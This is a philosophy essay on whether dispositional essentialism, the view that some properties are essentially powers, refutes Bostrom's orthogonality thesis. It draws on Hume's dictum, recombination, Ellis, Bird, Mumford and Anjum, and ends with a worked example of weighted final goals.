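# Dispositional essentialism as an objection to the orthogonality thesis

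## The orthogonality thesis and the Humean ideas that support it

The orthogonality thesis is, roughly, the claim that an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent and still have almost any goals, because great intelligence does not bring particular goals with it. The standard statement is in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and people who worry about advanced AI rely heavily on the thesis. If it is true, a machine could be more intelligent than its makers and still pursue something worthless or dangerous.

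Dispositional essentialism is the metaphysical view that at least some real properties are by nature capacities for particular outcomes and could not exist without being such capacities. If intelligence is such a property and its nature includes certain aims, then nothing could have the intelligence without the aims, and the two would not combine freely. The strength of this objection to the orthogonality thesis depends on what exactly the thesis claims and how its defenders support it.

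### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where each point is a possible agent. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. On his view agents can sit almost anywhere on the graph, since a mind of "more or less any" degree of intelligence could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". Bostrom's examples are AIs that want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or maximize the number of paperclips.

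Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions, so one impossible pairing of intelligence and goal would not refute him. His "in principle" sets aside how hard such an agent would be to build. He adds in a note that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might not be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to make the intelligence.

He names a few exceptions himself. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. An agent may also have to build its motivations into its decision-making before they count as its own, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. These limits only affect unintelligent minds with complicated goals. Among minds that can modify themselves, one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, but nothing stops it from being highly intelligent for a while. An essentialist who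 was right about intelligence would have found a more serious exception, a goal that a highly intelligent mind could not have, or could not lack, even for a moment.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is working out how to get what one already wants. He distinguishes it from rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible ends. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares normally about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, Bostrom allows that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.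 This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend, and a critic who starts from a broader notion of intelligence risks arguing against a different claim.

### A claim about what is possible

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, not which ones engineers are likely to build. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it as a claim about the whole space of possible designs for thinking agents, of the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that...". A single design that cannot take on a certain goal is therefore no counterexample. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a general-purpose agent that can only care about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to make AIXI-tl care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world, but some other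 design might. The thesis does conflict with any claim that every AI, however people build it, will end up with the same final goal, whether that is its own survival or the good of all sapient life.

Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that if a goal is tractable (there is a feasible way to work out which actions would achieve it), then some possible agent pursues it. This condition excludes goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special complication or defect, and that the only difficulty lies in working out how to achieve the goal. To make this plausible, he imagines aliens who offer a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no trouble working out how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same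 way. He draws on David Hume's remark that statements about what is and what ought to be are of different types. An agent can work out how many paperclips a plan would yield, which is a question of fact, and act on the answer without any view about what is worth doing.

Yudkowsky also has a counting argument. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He admits that this argument would work equally well for any property. This makes it weak against someone who claims that a combination of intelligence and goals is impossible. There are infinitely many triangles, but none has four sides. The number of possible minds helps only if nothing in the nature of intelligence or goals rules the combination out, and an essentialist thinks something might.

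So it matters which sort of possibility is at issue. On the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A married bachelor is logically impossible, as replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" shows. Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case given the natures of things. Gold with atomic number 78 is metaphysically impossible, because a substance with that number would not be gold however closely it resembled it. The description contains no contradiction, though, and chemists had to find out by experiment that gold has atomic number 79. Something is naturally possible if the actual laws of nature allow it, so travel faster than light is naturally impossible. All three examples appear in the encyclopedia's survey *Varieties of Modality* (2012). Many philosophers think that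 the laws could have been different, and so that faster-than-light travel is still metaphysically possible, but others, including Sydney Shoemaker, Brian Ellis and Alexander Bird, hold that the laws are metaphysically necessary.

Bostrom's phrase is "logically possible", which, taken strictly, makes the thesis easy to defend. A brilliant planner that only wants to count sand involves no contradiction as he uses the words, and an essentialist can accept this, just as a chemist can accept that "gold with atomic number 78" involves no contradiction. But people who use the thesis to think about machines want to know what minds there could really be, and a consistent description does not settle that. Bostrom's remark that one can easily conceive of such an AI does not settle it either, since people could once conceive of gold with a different atomic number. The essentialist objects to the thesis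 read as a claim about metaphysical possibility.

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson would resist this move. They hold that there is only one space of possible worlds, and that the gold example shows how the word "gold" works without revealing any further limit on what is possible. If they are right, it is much harder for the essentialist to claim that a mind we can coherently describe is impossible.

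### Hume's dictum and recombination

The most general reason to think that intelligence and goals combine freely in the metaphysical sense is Hume's dictum, the principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. Louis deRosset (2009), in *Production and Necessity*, illustrates it with the queen and the throne on which she happened to sit today. She could have existed without ever touching that throne, and the throne could have existed without her. A connection between them that held in every possible world would be baffling. Hume applied the same thought to causes and effects and wrote that "any thing may produce any thing", although deRosset leaves open whether Hume himself held the modern dictum.

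Recombination, the positive counterpart of the dictum, is the principle that distinct things can exist together or apart in any arrangement. Noah Gordon (2023), in *Resurrecting the Hume's Dictum argument against metaethical non-naturalism*, discusses David Armstrong's version, which covers fundamental properties. With two objects and two fundamental properties, each object can have both properties, only the first, only the second, or neither. These four options for each object give sixteen patterns, all of which are possible on Armstrong's principle. If every pattern is possible, any arrangement of one group of fundamental properties can occur without any property from a separate group. Nothing in the first group therefore requires anything in the second, which is a form of Hume's dictum.

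The dictum applies only to distinct things. Nothing can be a red square without being red, but Humeans can accept this because being red is part of being a red square. The version of the dictum that deRosset discusses also lets a whole depend on its parts. So the dictum supports the free combination of intelligence and goals only if we already assume that they are distinct in the right way. Armstrong's principle applies to fundamental properties, and it is far from obvious that intelligence is one.

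The case for the dictum is also weaker than its popularity suggests. DeRosset observes that philosophers use it more often than they argue for it. The usual argument is that no matter how closely we inspect a thing, we never find a feature that necessarily connects it to something else. DeRosset argues that this observation supports rejecting the dictum just as well as accepting it. He relies on Saul Kripke's claim that people have their origins necessarily, so that the queen could not have grown from any other sperm and egg. Gordon is more sympathetic to the dictum. He thinks that recombination is attractive as a simple and systematic account of what is possible, and that anyone who accepts it for that reason is committed to a version of the dictum. He also mentions the older argument from conceivability, which says that because we can conceive of one thing without the other, one could exist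 without the other. The gold example shows why an essentialist will not find the argument from conceivability persuasive.

### Two doctrines with Hume's name

The Humean theory of motivation, which is easy to confuse with Hume's dictum, holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act, and that a desire must also be present. Someone who believes that the building is on fire will usually run for the door. As Iain Law explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Humeans can accept links of this sort between belief and motivation. They can attribute the running to a desire to stay alive, but they deny that the belief *must* bring motivation with it. Neil Sinhababu, whose 2009 defence of the theory Bostrom cites, adds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises.

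The Humean theory of motivation is about psychology, while Hume's dictum is about everything that exists, and a philosopher could hold either without the other. Someone who agrees with Kripke that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg has to give up the dictum, but can still think that action requires desire. A philosopher who accepts the dictum can think that certain beliefs in fact motivate people without the help of desire, as long as this connection is contingent.

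Bostrom appeals to the Humean theory of motivation, which helps him answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would inevitably reach certain beliefs, for example about what is good, and that these beliefs would necessarily give it certain motives. If beliefs never motivate by themselves, the last step of this objection fails.

Both doctrines appear in an argument about moral motivation. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, which looks back at his book *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith lists three claims that each seem true but seem inconsistent with each other. The first is that moral judgements express beliefs about matters of fact. The second is that someone who judges an act to be right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it. The third is that motivation takes a desire plus a belief about means, where desire and belief are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences".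 If they are distinct in that sense, a moral belief should not be able to guarantee a desire. DeRosset lists Smith's book among the works that apply Hume's dictum to ethics.

Smith's case for treating belief and desire as distinct starts from how each responds to evidence. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge tends to stop believing it on seeing an empty shelf. Someone who wants there to be milk in the fridge tends to go on wanting it, and may go to the shop. No single state could respond in both ways to the same fact. An opponent might still propose a compound state, half belief and half desire, whose halves always occur together. Smith replies that the opponent must then say that the halves cannot be separated, "not even modally", which means in no possible case. He thinks ordinary life shows that they can be, because depression can take away people's motivation to do what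 they still believe is right.

Getting from Smith's argument to the orthogonality thesis takes two more steps. The first is to treat intelligence as Smith treats belief, as something distinct from any desire, which is plausible if intelligence is only a matter of predicting well and finding means to ends. The second step requires recombination, because Smith's argument shows at most that a given belief can occur without a given desire, while the thesis requires that almost any other desire could take its place.

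Danielle Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, rejects Smith's argument. She says ordinary experience shows only that depressed people *profess* moral convictions that fail to move them. Clinical studies find that depression impairs thinking as well as motivation, so these people may have lost the convictions too. On Bromwich's account, to believe something is in part to be disposed to act, think and feel as if it were so, which makes it look less natural to separate belief from motivation. Her example is a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. When a colleague asks if she knew this, Margot shakes her head and says she had no idea any marine turtles were dying out. She also has no expectations about what an article on flatbacks will report. It is hard to see in what sense she believes it. Bromwich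 concludes that every belief can motivate without help from an independent desire.

Like the essentialist, she starts from the nature of a state and works out what someone in that state must be disposed to do. Her view poses only a limited threat to orthogonality, though. An agent disposed to act as if flatback turtles were endangered might protect them or hurry to collect the last shells, depending on its goals. Moral beliefs are more of a problem, because on her view someone who believes that adultery is wrong is thereby disposed to be faithful. But that would count against the thesis only if high intelligence guaranteed moral beliefs.

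### Which support the essentialist attacks

Bostrom prepared for trouble of this kind, and he describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory of motivation is false:

- Beliefs might sometimes motivate unaided, and an agent could still have standing desires strong enough to override them. It could then pursue any course of action, however intelligent it was.
- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate on their own.
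- Someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it plays the part that beliefs and desires play in people, and build it so that it would pursue any given final goal.

These are good replies to a critic who thinks that knowing the good compels an agent to pursue it. But each assumes that intelligence can be combined with overriding desires, a lack of certain beliefs, or an alien constitution that is open to any goal. Bostrom can defend his thesis without Hume's view of motivation, but it would be much harder to defend without free combination.

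This is why the essentialist targets the metaphysical support. She can agree with Hume that no belief moves anyone without a desire, and with Smith about depression. She suggests that intelligence may be a power, a property that by its nature disposes whatever has it towards a certain outcome in every possible world where the property exists. If so, intelligence and that disposition are not distinct, and nothing could have the first without the second. A stronger desire might outweigh the disposition but could not remove it.

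Refuting the dictum would not by itself refute the thesis, because Yudkowsky has an argument for the thesis that doesn't rely on the dictum. Researchers have written formulas for agents with enormous computing power in which any goal can be inserted without changing the rest of the formula. Essentialists have to explain either why such a formula fails to describe an intelligent agent, or which part of it contains the aim they think belongs to intelligence.

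## What dispositional essentialism says about properties and possibility

The essentialist's suggestion about intelligence comes from a more general dispute about what properties are. Philosophers have mostly argued about it using properties from physics, because it is clearer what those properties make things do. With electric charge, for example, the two sides agree about the physics and disagree only about what could have been different.

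### Could charge have obeyed other laws?

Two electrons repel each other. Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r as

F = k q₁q₂ / r²

where k is a constant, so at twice the distance the force is a quarter as strong. (Physicists now have more exact laws, but the dispute would be the same for those.) Imagine a world where the force falls off with the cube of the distance, so that at twice the distance it is an eighth as strong. Either charge obeys a different law in that world, or the particles there have no charge and have some other property that resembles it.

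Categoricalists say that it is charge under a different law. They think charge is a categorical property, whose nature does not settle what its bearer does, and that what the bearer does also depends on the laws of nature. David Armstrong and David Lewis both held this, although they disagreed about laws. For Armstrong, a law is a relation between universals, which are properties understood as single things, each wholly present in everything that has it. In *Non-Humean theories of natural necessity*, Hildebrand writes the relation as N(F,G) and defines it so that whenever it holds between F and G, all Fs must be Gs. But it need not have held. Schrenk explains in *The Bookkeeper and the Lumberjack* that Armstrong's kind of necessity operates in this world and does not extend to other possible ones. Lewis did without this relation. He thought the world was at bottom a vast arrangement of local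 qualities, and that the laws belong to the summary of it that best combines simplicity with information. If charged particles had moved differently, the best summary might have contained an inverse-cube law.

Dispositional essentialists say that the imagined world contains no charge. In *Dispositional essentialism*, Ellis and Lierse (1994) reject what they call the Contingency Thesis, the claim that the same kinds of things could have obeyed different laws. They think something is an electron because of how it is disposed to interact with fields and other particles. Their example is the strength of an electric field at a point, which is the force that would act on a unit of positive charge there. On their view, field strength is by nature a disposition to exert that force on a unit charge placed at the point, so the law that it does so holds wherever there are such fields.

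Alexander Bird, in *Nature's Metaphysics* (2007), says that laws "spring from within the properties themselves", and he shows how to derive one. Applied to charge, his derivation goes like this:

1. By its nature, charge disposes whatever has it to exert the Coulomb force on other charges.
2. So in any possible world, if a charged thing were at a distance r from another charge, it would exert that force.
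3. Take any charged thing in any world and suppose that there is another charge at distance r. By step 2, it exerts the Coulomb force.
4. Step 3 did not depend on which thing or which world we took, so charged things obey Coulomb's law in every world.

Coulomb's law is then necessary in the way that gold necessarily has atomic number 79. Charge might not have existed, and a world with an inverse-cube law is still possible, but its particles have a different property, which people there might also call "charge".

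### Why think that properties are powers?

Ellis and Lierse rely most on what they call the argument from science. Physicists describe nearly all the most basic properties as dispositions. Mass is a body's capacity to resist acceleration and to attract other bodies, and charge is a power to exert and feel electric forces. So some dispositions are basic, unless these properties turn out to depend on categorical ones, which Ellis and Lierse see no reason to expect. They consider this argument decisive, but I think a categoricalist can fairly answer that physicists describe properties by their effects because effects are all anyone can measure. A property's nature may include more than the effects by which we detect it.

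But if the nature of charge is independent of what charge does, some other property could have played exactly the same role, and nobody could have told the difference. We would know what charge does but never what it is. Lewis accepted this, saying that nobody had promised him he could know everything. Bird thinks the problem is worse than Lewis allowed, because two different properties might share that role in our own world. If "charge" means the property that plays the role, the word might then fail to refer to any one property. Jonathan Schaffer, who defends categoricalism, argues that we can know these natures after all, and that doubts about them are no harder to answer than other sceptical doubts. So the argument shows that positing hidden natures is a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that such natures are impossible.

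Powers may also help to explain why nature is so regular. Hildebrand compares nature to a deck of cards sorted by suit, which anyone who found it would suspect had been arranged. Armstrong explains the order by laws imposed on things from outside, while the essentialist explains it by the natures of the things themselves. For Lewis there is no deeper explanation, and whether that is a defect depends on how much one thinks the regularity needs explaining.

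Categoricalists argue that a vase remains fragile while it sits undisturbed on a shelf, so some enduring non-dispositional feature, such as its structure, must explain its fragility. They also argue that two things could not differ *only* in their dispositions, since nothing would explain the difference. Ellis and Lierse reply that the explanation can itself be a disposition. If two people differ in mathematical ability, they must also differ in some other way, but that could be a difference in their capacity to recognize patterns. This seems right to me, because the categoricalists' arguments show that a disposition needs an explanation, but not that the explanation has to be categorical.

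Ellis and Lierse do not count every disposition as a power. Vases, ecosystems, personalities and fabrics can all be fragile, but they have no inner nature in common, and people group them together only because they all need careful handling. If intelligence is like fragility, then we cannot draw conclusions about it from the case of charge. Bird accepts some powers outside fundamental physics, so whether intelligence is a power remains open.

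### The regress objection

If every property is a power, then to say what charge is we have to mention force, to say what force is we have to mention acceleration, and so on. Each property gets its nature from others, and none seems to have a nature independent of the rest. Armstrong objected that such a world contains too little that is actual.

Ellis and Lierse avoid the problem by accepting some categorical properties, including shape and relations in space and time. Charges make things move, motion is a change of distance, and distance is not a power, so the chain ends. Bird has a harder task because he thinks all fundamental properties are powers. He answers that a property's place in the whole network of powers can determine which property it is. Similarly, you could identify each station on a railway map with no names by its connections, provided no two stations had the same pattern.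 This shows how pure powers could differ from one another, but someone who shares Armstrong's worry will still ask what the things in the network are.

The network also makes it harder for Bird to explain laws. If laws are the links in the network, and the links give properties their natures, it is odd to say that the properties explain the laws. Some philosophers therefore prefer a variant in which a power has a nature of its own, a quality, that gives its bearer certain dispositions. Builes adopts this variant in *A Humean Non-Humeanism* and illustrates it with the shape of a ball. Being a sphere is not itself a disposition, but spheres are disposed to roll because of their shape. Which version is right makes little difference to the argument about intelligence, because on both, nothing can have the property without the dispositions.

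Some laws fit neither version well. The total amount of charge never changes, for example, but it is hard to see how this follows from what each charged thing is disposed to do. Hildebrand lists conservation laws among the standing difficulties for the view. Ellis and Lierse concede that such laws don't come from the powers of particular things, and suggest that they belong to the nature of the kind of world we live in.

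### The breach of Hume's dictum

The objection to powers that matters most for the orthogonality thesis is that they violate Hume's dictum, which denies necessary connections between distinct things. Builes applies the dictum to "wholly distinct entities", meaning things that share no parts and don't overlap in space or time. His illustration is a pair of lights that must, in every possible world, be on and off at the same moments. We would naturally ask how the second light could respond to the first, and why the two could never be out of step. Powers seem to create connections of this sort. If the world is deterministic and everything in it acts from its powers, the way things are now metaphysically necessitates how they will be tomorrow.

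One possible reply is to doubt the dictum, as deRosset does, but Builes tries to keep it. He asks us to imagine a world with a single particle. If the particle is a series of momentary stages, the earlier stages necessitate the later ones, which are distinct from them. But if the same particle is wholly present at each moment, the connection is only between a thing and itself, which the dictum allows. This helps with the single particle, but the reply needs something more to cover charge, because two particles that repel each other are distinct however long each lasts.

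Builes's formulation of the dictum concerns distinct *entities*, so he says that a Humean can accept some necessary connections among the properties of a single thing. An object with five units of mass cannot also have seven, for example, and a Humean could even allow that having a certain shape requires having a certain colour. An agent's intelligence and goals are properties of a single thing, so the dictum in this form doesn't imply that they can vary independently. That conclusion requires a stronger principle about properties, such as Armstrong's.

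### Schwarz on recombination

Lewis thought that recombination showed the laws of nature to be contingent. People eat bread and people starve, so by recombination there is a possible world in which a duplicate of an episode of eating bread is followed by a duplicate of an episode of starving. In that world, bread does not nourish. He added that his opponents might say this begs the question.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Humean Necessitarianism?*, a blog post from 2006, argues that recombination and necessary laws are compatible. Nobody thinks that *all* properties recombine. A round thing cannot exist alongside something that has the property of inhabiting a world without round objects. Lewis therefore restricted his principle to intrinsic properties, and Schwarz points out that "intrinsic" has two meanings in this debate:

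- In the Humean sense, a property is intrinsic if a thing's having it places no constraint on the intrinsic properties of other things.
- In the sense that friends of powers seem to have in mind, a property is intrinsic if a thing has it in virtue of itself, and not in virtue of its relations to other things.

If charge is a power, it is intrinsic only in the latter sense. An electron has its charge in virtue of itself, but putting two electrons side by side constrains what happens to each. Lewis's principle covers only properties that are intrinsic in the Humean sense, so it doesn't apply to charge, and the essentialist can accept it. Schwarz concludes that the two sides really disagree about which properties are intrinsic in the Humean sense, and about whether facts about causes and laws reduce to facts about ordinary properties or the other way round.

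A commenter on the post objected that the principle is interestingly true only if some natural properties are intrinsic in the Humean sense, and essentialists deny that any are. Schwarz replied that the matter was mostly terminological. I think the commenter is right that the principle loses most of its use if essentialism is true, and Schwarz is right that it doesn't become false. Either way, recombination cannot show that intelligence can be combined with any goal unless intelligence is intrinsic in the Humean sense, which the essentialist denies.

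### Which combinations the view forbids

Dispositional essentialism rules out only cases in which a property lacks its own dispositional profile, the full set of dispositions that the property gives its bearer. This leaves many possibilities open, as the case of charge shows.

| Combination | Does dispositional essentialism allow it? |
|---|---|
| Charge in something with no disposition to exert or feel electric forces | No |
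| Charge with an inverse-cube law | No, since the property would not be charge |
| A world without charge, where another property follows an inverse-cube law | Yes |
| Mass without charge | Yes, and neutrons are an example |
| Charge without mass | Yes, as far as this view goes, though physicists know of no such particle |
| Mass and charge in one thing, with opposite effects | Yes, and electrons are an example |
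| A charged thing that never meets another charge | Yes |

Two electrons attract each other because of their mass and repel each other because of their charge. The repulsion is more than 10⁴² times stronger, so the electrons move apart, but each still has both powers. Nothing in the nature of either power excludes the other or requires it.

Essentialists often hold further views that do restrict which properties can occur together. Ellis thinks that there are natural kinds with essences of their own, so that nothing could be an electron without having the mass, charge and spin of an electron. But other kinds of particle can still have an electron's charge. The muon, for example, has exactly that charge and about 207 times the mass. Similarly, if some kind of mind had certain goals essentially, it would not follow that every equally intelligent mind had them.

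Ellis and Lierse also hold that no two things can differ only in a single disposition. If so, two agents with different final goals must differ in some other way too. That is probably true of any two real agents, whose goals presumably depend on how they work inside. But it doesn't follow that they must differ in intelligence.

If intelligence and the desire to make paperclips are two separate powers, dispositional essentialism gives no reason to think they can't occur together, or that either can't occur alone. Someone who thinks all properties are powers could therefore still accept the orthogonality thesis. The objection to the thesis depends on the further claim that some aim belongs to the profile of intelligence, as repelling other electrons belongs to the profile of an electron's charge.

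### Having a power and manifesting it

Even where dispositional essentialism does rule something out, it rules out only the absence of a disposition, and a disposition need not manifest. Salt kept in a dry cupboard is soluble even if it never dissolves. More importantly for the argument, a disposition can fail to manifest even in the right circumstances.

Schrenk (2009), in *The Powerlessness of Necessity*, denies that a power, once something triggers it, necessitates its manifestation. He builds his case on an example of Bird's. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction. As radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism pushes boron rods into the pile, where they absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction. The uranium has not changed and still has its disposition. Schrenk does not dispute here that certain kinds of things must have certain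 powers, such as that salt is necessarily soluble.

Schrenk argues that if one condition necessitates another, it still does so when further conditions are added. If being above critical mass made a chain reaction metaphysically necessary, then being above critical mass with boron rods inserted would make it necessary too, but the rods can prevent the reaction. Ellis can answer this, since he says that the manifestation must follow unless something masks it. Schrenk replies that this leaves the intermediate cases unexplained. Suppose someone gradually pulls the rods out, so that the pile gets closer to a chain reaction. Something is pushing it that way at every stage, but the necessary connection applies only when the rods are completely out.

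An essentialist could say that the total state of the surroundings, up to the last moment before the outcome, necessitates that outcome, which leaves no room for interference. But Schrenk points out that such detailed states would probably occur only once, if at all, and that a necessary link between them no longer resembles a power that uranium has wherever it is.

I find Schrenk's argument convincing for uranium but less so for charge, because it is about processes that take time, where something can interfere between the trigger and the outcome. In Ellis and Lierse's example of the electric field, the force acts on the charge as soon as the charge is at the point. Other forces may stop the charge from moving, but they don't stop the field from exerting its force. Bird accordingly argues that the step from a disposition to what its bearer would do, step 2 in the derivation above, holds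 for fundamental powers even if it fails for uranium. But thinking and deciding take time and can be interfered with, so if intelligence is a power, it will be more like the uranium than like the field.

Vetter and Busse discuss the theory that something is possible if and only if some object has a disposition for it. They argue that nothing in the theory rules out perfect masks, which would make it impossible for a disposition ever to manifest, and they present this as a problem for the theory. This suggests that having a power towards an outcome may not guarantee that the outcome is possible.

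### Powers that only tend towards their manifestations

Rani Lill Anjum and Stephen Mumford hold that a power, by its nature, can fail to manifest. *Powers as Causal Truthmakers* (Anjum and Mumford 2014, written in 2008) argues that causes never necessitate their effects. A match lights because someone strikes its dry tip against a rough surface in the presence of oxygen. The same causes could have been present along with a gust of wind, and the match would not have lit. So these causes produced the flame without guaranteeing it. Anjum and Mumford say it doesn't help to add the absence of wind to the list of causes, because there could always be another interference that the list leaves out.

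An opponent could insist on including everything in the situation and ruling out all additions. Anjum and Mumford answer that this removes the best test of whether something is necessary, which is to see whether it still holds when we add to the situation. For example, being a man necessitates being mortal because a man will still be mortal whatever else we add to his description. A claim that holds only because additions are ruled out has not passed this test. They also say that their view is consistent with determinism, since the whole history of the world might be fixed by something other than the nature of causation.

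On this view, powers have their own kind of modality. Mumford and Anjum (2011), in *Dispositional modality*, describe it as stronger than pure contingency and weaker than necessity. It is possible, in the thinnest sense, for a struck match to turn into a chicken, but matches tend to light instead. In the logic they sketch, if a thing is disposed to be F, then it is possible but not necessary that it is F. Their book *What Tends to Be* finds such tendencies everywhere from fundamental physics to morality, and in *Powers, Causation and Probability* they suggest that agency and intentionality also depend on them.

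If they are right, what follows for a link between intelligence and aims depends on the kind of link. Suppose first that intelligence is a power to *acquire* a certain aim, perhaps concern for others, so that having the aim is the power's manifestation. Then, on their view, an intelligent agent need not have the aim. Other powers might prevent it, as the rods prevent the chain reaction, and an engineer might deliberately build such a preventer into a machine. An agent of any intelligence could lack the aim, as the orthogonality thesis says.

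Suppose instead that *having the aim* is itself the disposition, and belongs to the profile of intelligence. Then every intelligent agent has the aim, even on Anjum and Mumford's view. They accept that a kind of thing can have certain dispositions necessarily, and deny only that it must manifest them. Such an aim might work like the power that Builes, following other philosophers, finds in pain. Pain by its nature makes people try to avoid it, but they go to the dentist anyway. In the same way, an intelligent agent might always have some inclination towards the good of others and still spend its whole existence making paperclips, because a stronger goal always outweighed it.

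This version does conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because it implies that no highly intelligent agent could have making paperclips as its *only* final goal. How much the conflict matters depends on how strong the inclination must be. The nature of charge fixes how strongly two electrons repel each other at a given distance. If the nature of intelligence does not similarly fix the strength of the inclination, a highly intelligent agent could have one too faint to affect anything it does.

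## The argument from essential powers against free combination

To turn the case of charge into an objection to the orthogonality thesis, an essentialist has to claim that some final goals belong to the profile of intelligence. The objection then goes like this:

1. Intelligence is a power.
2. A power has its directedness essentially. In every possible world where it exists, it is for the same manifestation, whether or not that manifestation ever occurs.
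3. The directedness of intelligence includes certain final goals.
4. So nothing could be intelligent without those goals.
5. Those goals exclude many others.
6. So intelligence cannot be combined with many final goals, and the orthogonality thesis is false.

No published work seems to state this whole argument. It is a reconstruction from claims that different philosophers hold separately, and someone who accepts one premise may well reject another.

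The nearest thing to it is a blog essay by Gonçalo Costa, *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, which follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Costa says people naturally and necessarily desire the supreme good. The intellect judges what is good, and the will follows unless passions get in the way. He concludes that a machine with true intelligence greater than ours would see more clearly than we do that exterminating humanity is evil, and would not do it. He also thinks no such machine could exist. But Costa does not discuss powers in the essentialist's sense, and by intelligence he means the ability to grasp universals and the essences of things. Bostrom could reply that a machine without this ability might still plan well enough to exterminate everyone. The numbered argument conflicts with Bostrom's thesis only if it uses "intelligence" in Bostrom's narrow sense throughout.

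### Who would accept the premises

Barack and Jaegle would accept something close to premise 1. In *Extended Intelligence* (2022) they define intelligence as a disposition, because calling a system intelligent implies that it has the potential to do certain things. They think dispositions are grounded in causal powers, but they don't argue for this.

To say that something has a disposition in this sense is to claim less than that it has a power. Friend and Kimpton-Nye, in *Dispositions and Powers* (2023), use the example of a medicine that makes people sleepy. Anyone can agree that the medicine is disposed to do this, but it is a further, controversial claim that the medicine has a property whose nature explains why it does. Similarly, one can agree that intelligent things are disposed to solve problems and still doubt that a single power explains this.

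Premise 2 is almost true by the definition of a power. Bird accepts it, and Ellis and Lierse trace similar ideas back to Shoemaker and to Rom Harré and E. H. Madden. Mumford and Anjum can accept it too, because the premise doesn't require the manifestation to occur. Lewis and David Armstrong are categoricalists, so they would reject premise 1.

Premise 3 is much harder to accept, and belief in powers is no reason to accept it, since salt is disposed to dissolve but has no goals. Support is more likely to come from followers of Aristotle. In *Man's Ultimate End*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that every agent acts for an end, because otherwise it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. But he distinguishes rational agents, which direct themselves to their ends, from things that lack reason, which are directed to theirs like an arrow aimed by an archer.

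This distinction could lead an Aristotelian to reject the argument as applied to machines. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats the ends of artefacts as imposed from outside, so an AI's ends would be like an arrow's. Someone who holds this view could think that human intelligence includes certain aims by nature, and that machines have only something resembling intelligence. Premise 1 would then be false of machines, and such a machine might still plan as well as any human and want only paperclips.

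*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology for a claim similar to premise 3. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values. The paper rejects the paperclip scenario because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. But premise 3 requires that a mind with a different history would also have to have particular values, and evidence about evolved minds doesn't show that.

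Step 4 also applies to anything with any intelligence at all. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, defends the orthogonality thesis in *General purpose intelligence* and quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. An essentialist could restrict the argument to very intelligent agents. But a large charge gives its bearer the same kinds of dispositions as a small one, so she would need to explain why intelligence brings a new aim only above a certain level.

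### Why a required goal is not enough

If the required goal is knowledge for its own sake, premises 1 to 3 don't rule out an intelligent agent that also wants paperclips. Stuart Armstrong suggests that engineers could combine two agents with different goals into one, with a procedure for balancing the goals, and that the result would probably be no less intelligent. He compares the combined agent to a committee of two.

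Let w be the weight that an agent gives to knowledge, between 0 and 1, so that it gives paperclips a weight of 1 − w. To score a plan, it multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up. Plan A yields 100 paperclips and 10 units of knowledge, and plan B yields 60 paperclips and 90 units of knowledge. The scores are

A: 100(1 − w) + 10w = 100 − 90w

B: 60(1 − w) + 90w = 60 + 30w

B scores higher if 60 + 30w > 100 − 90w, which simplifies to 120w > 40, or w > 1/3.

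| Weight on knowledge (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | A |
| 0.05 | 95.5 | 61.5 | A |
| 1/3 | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 55 | 75 | B |

An agent with w = 0.05 has knowledge as a final goal, as step 4 requires, but it chooses the same plan as an agent that cares only about paperclips. So even if step 4 is true of every intelligent agent, a superintelligent machine could still spend nearly all its effort on paperclips.

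The small weight can still make a difference when the agent can gain knowledge by giving up few paperclips. Suppose plan C yields 99 paperclips and 90 units of knowledge. The agent with w = 0.05 gives C a score of 98.55 and prefers it to A, while an agent that only wants paperclips prefers A. If the required goal were concern for people, a difference like this could matter a great deal to them.

An essentialist might therefore say that the nature of intelligence also sets a minimum weight for the required goal. But a weight means nothing until we choose units. If we measure knowledge in units a tenth of the size, A yields 100 units and B yields 900, and at w = 0.05 plan B now wins by 102 to 100. So the nature of intelligence would have to set a rate of exchange between knowledge and paperclips, and between knowledge and grains of sand, digits of pi and anything else an agent could want. Physicists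 can compare the electric force on an electron with any other force because all forces have the same unit, but goals have no obvious common unit.

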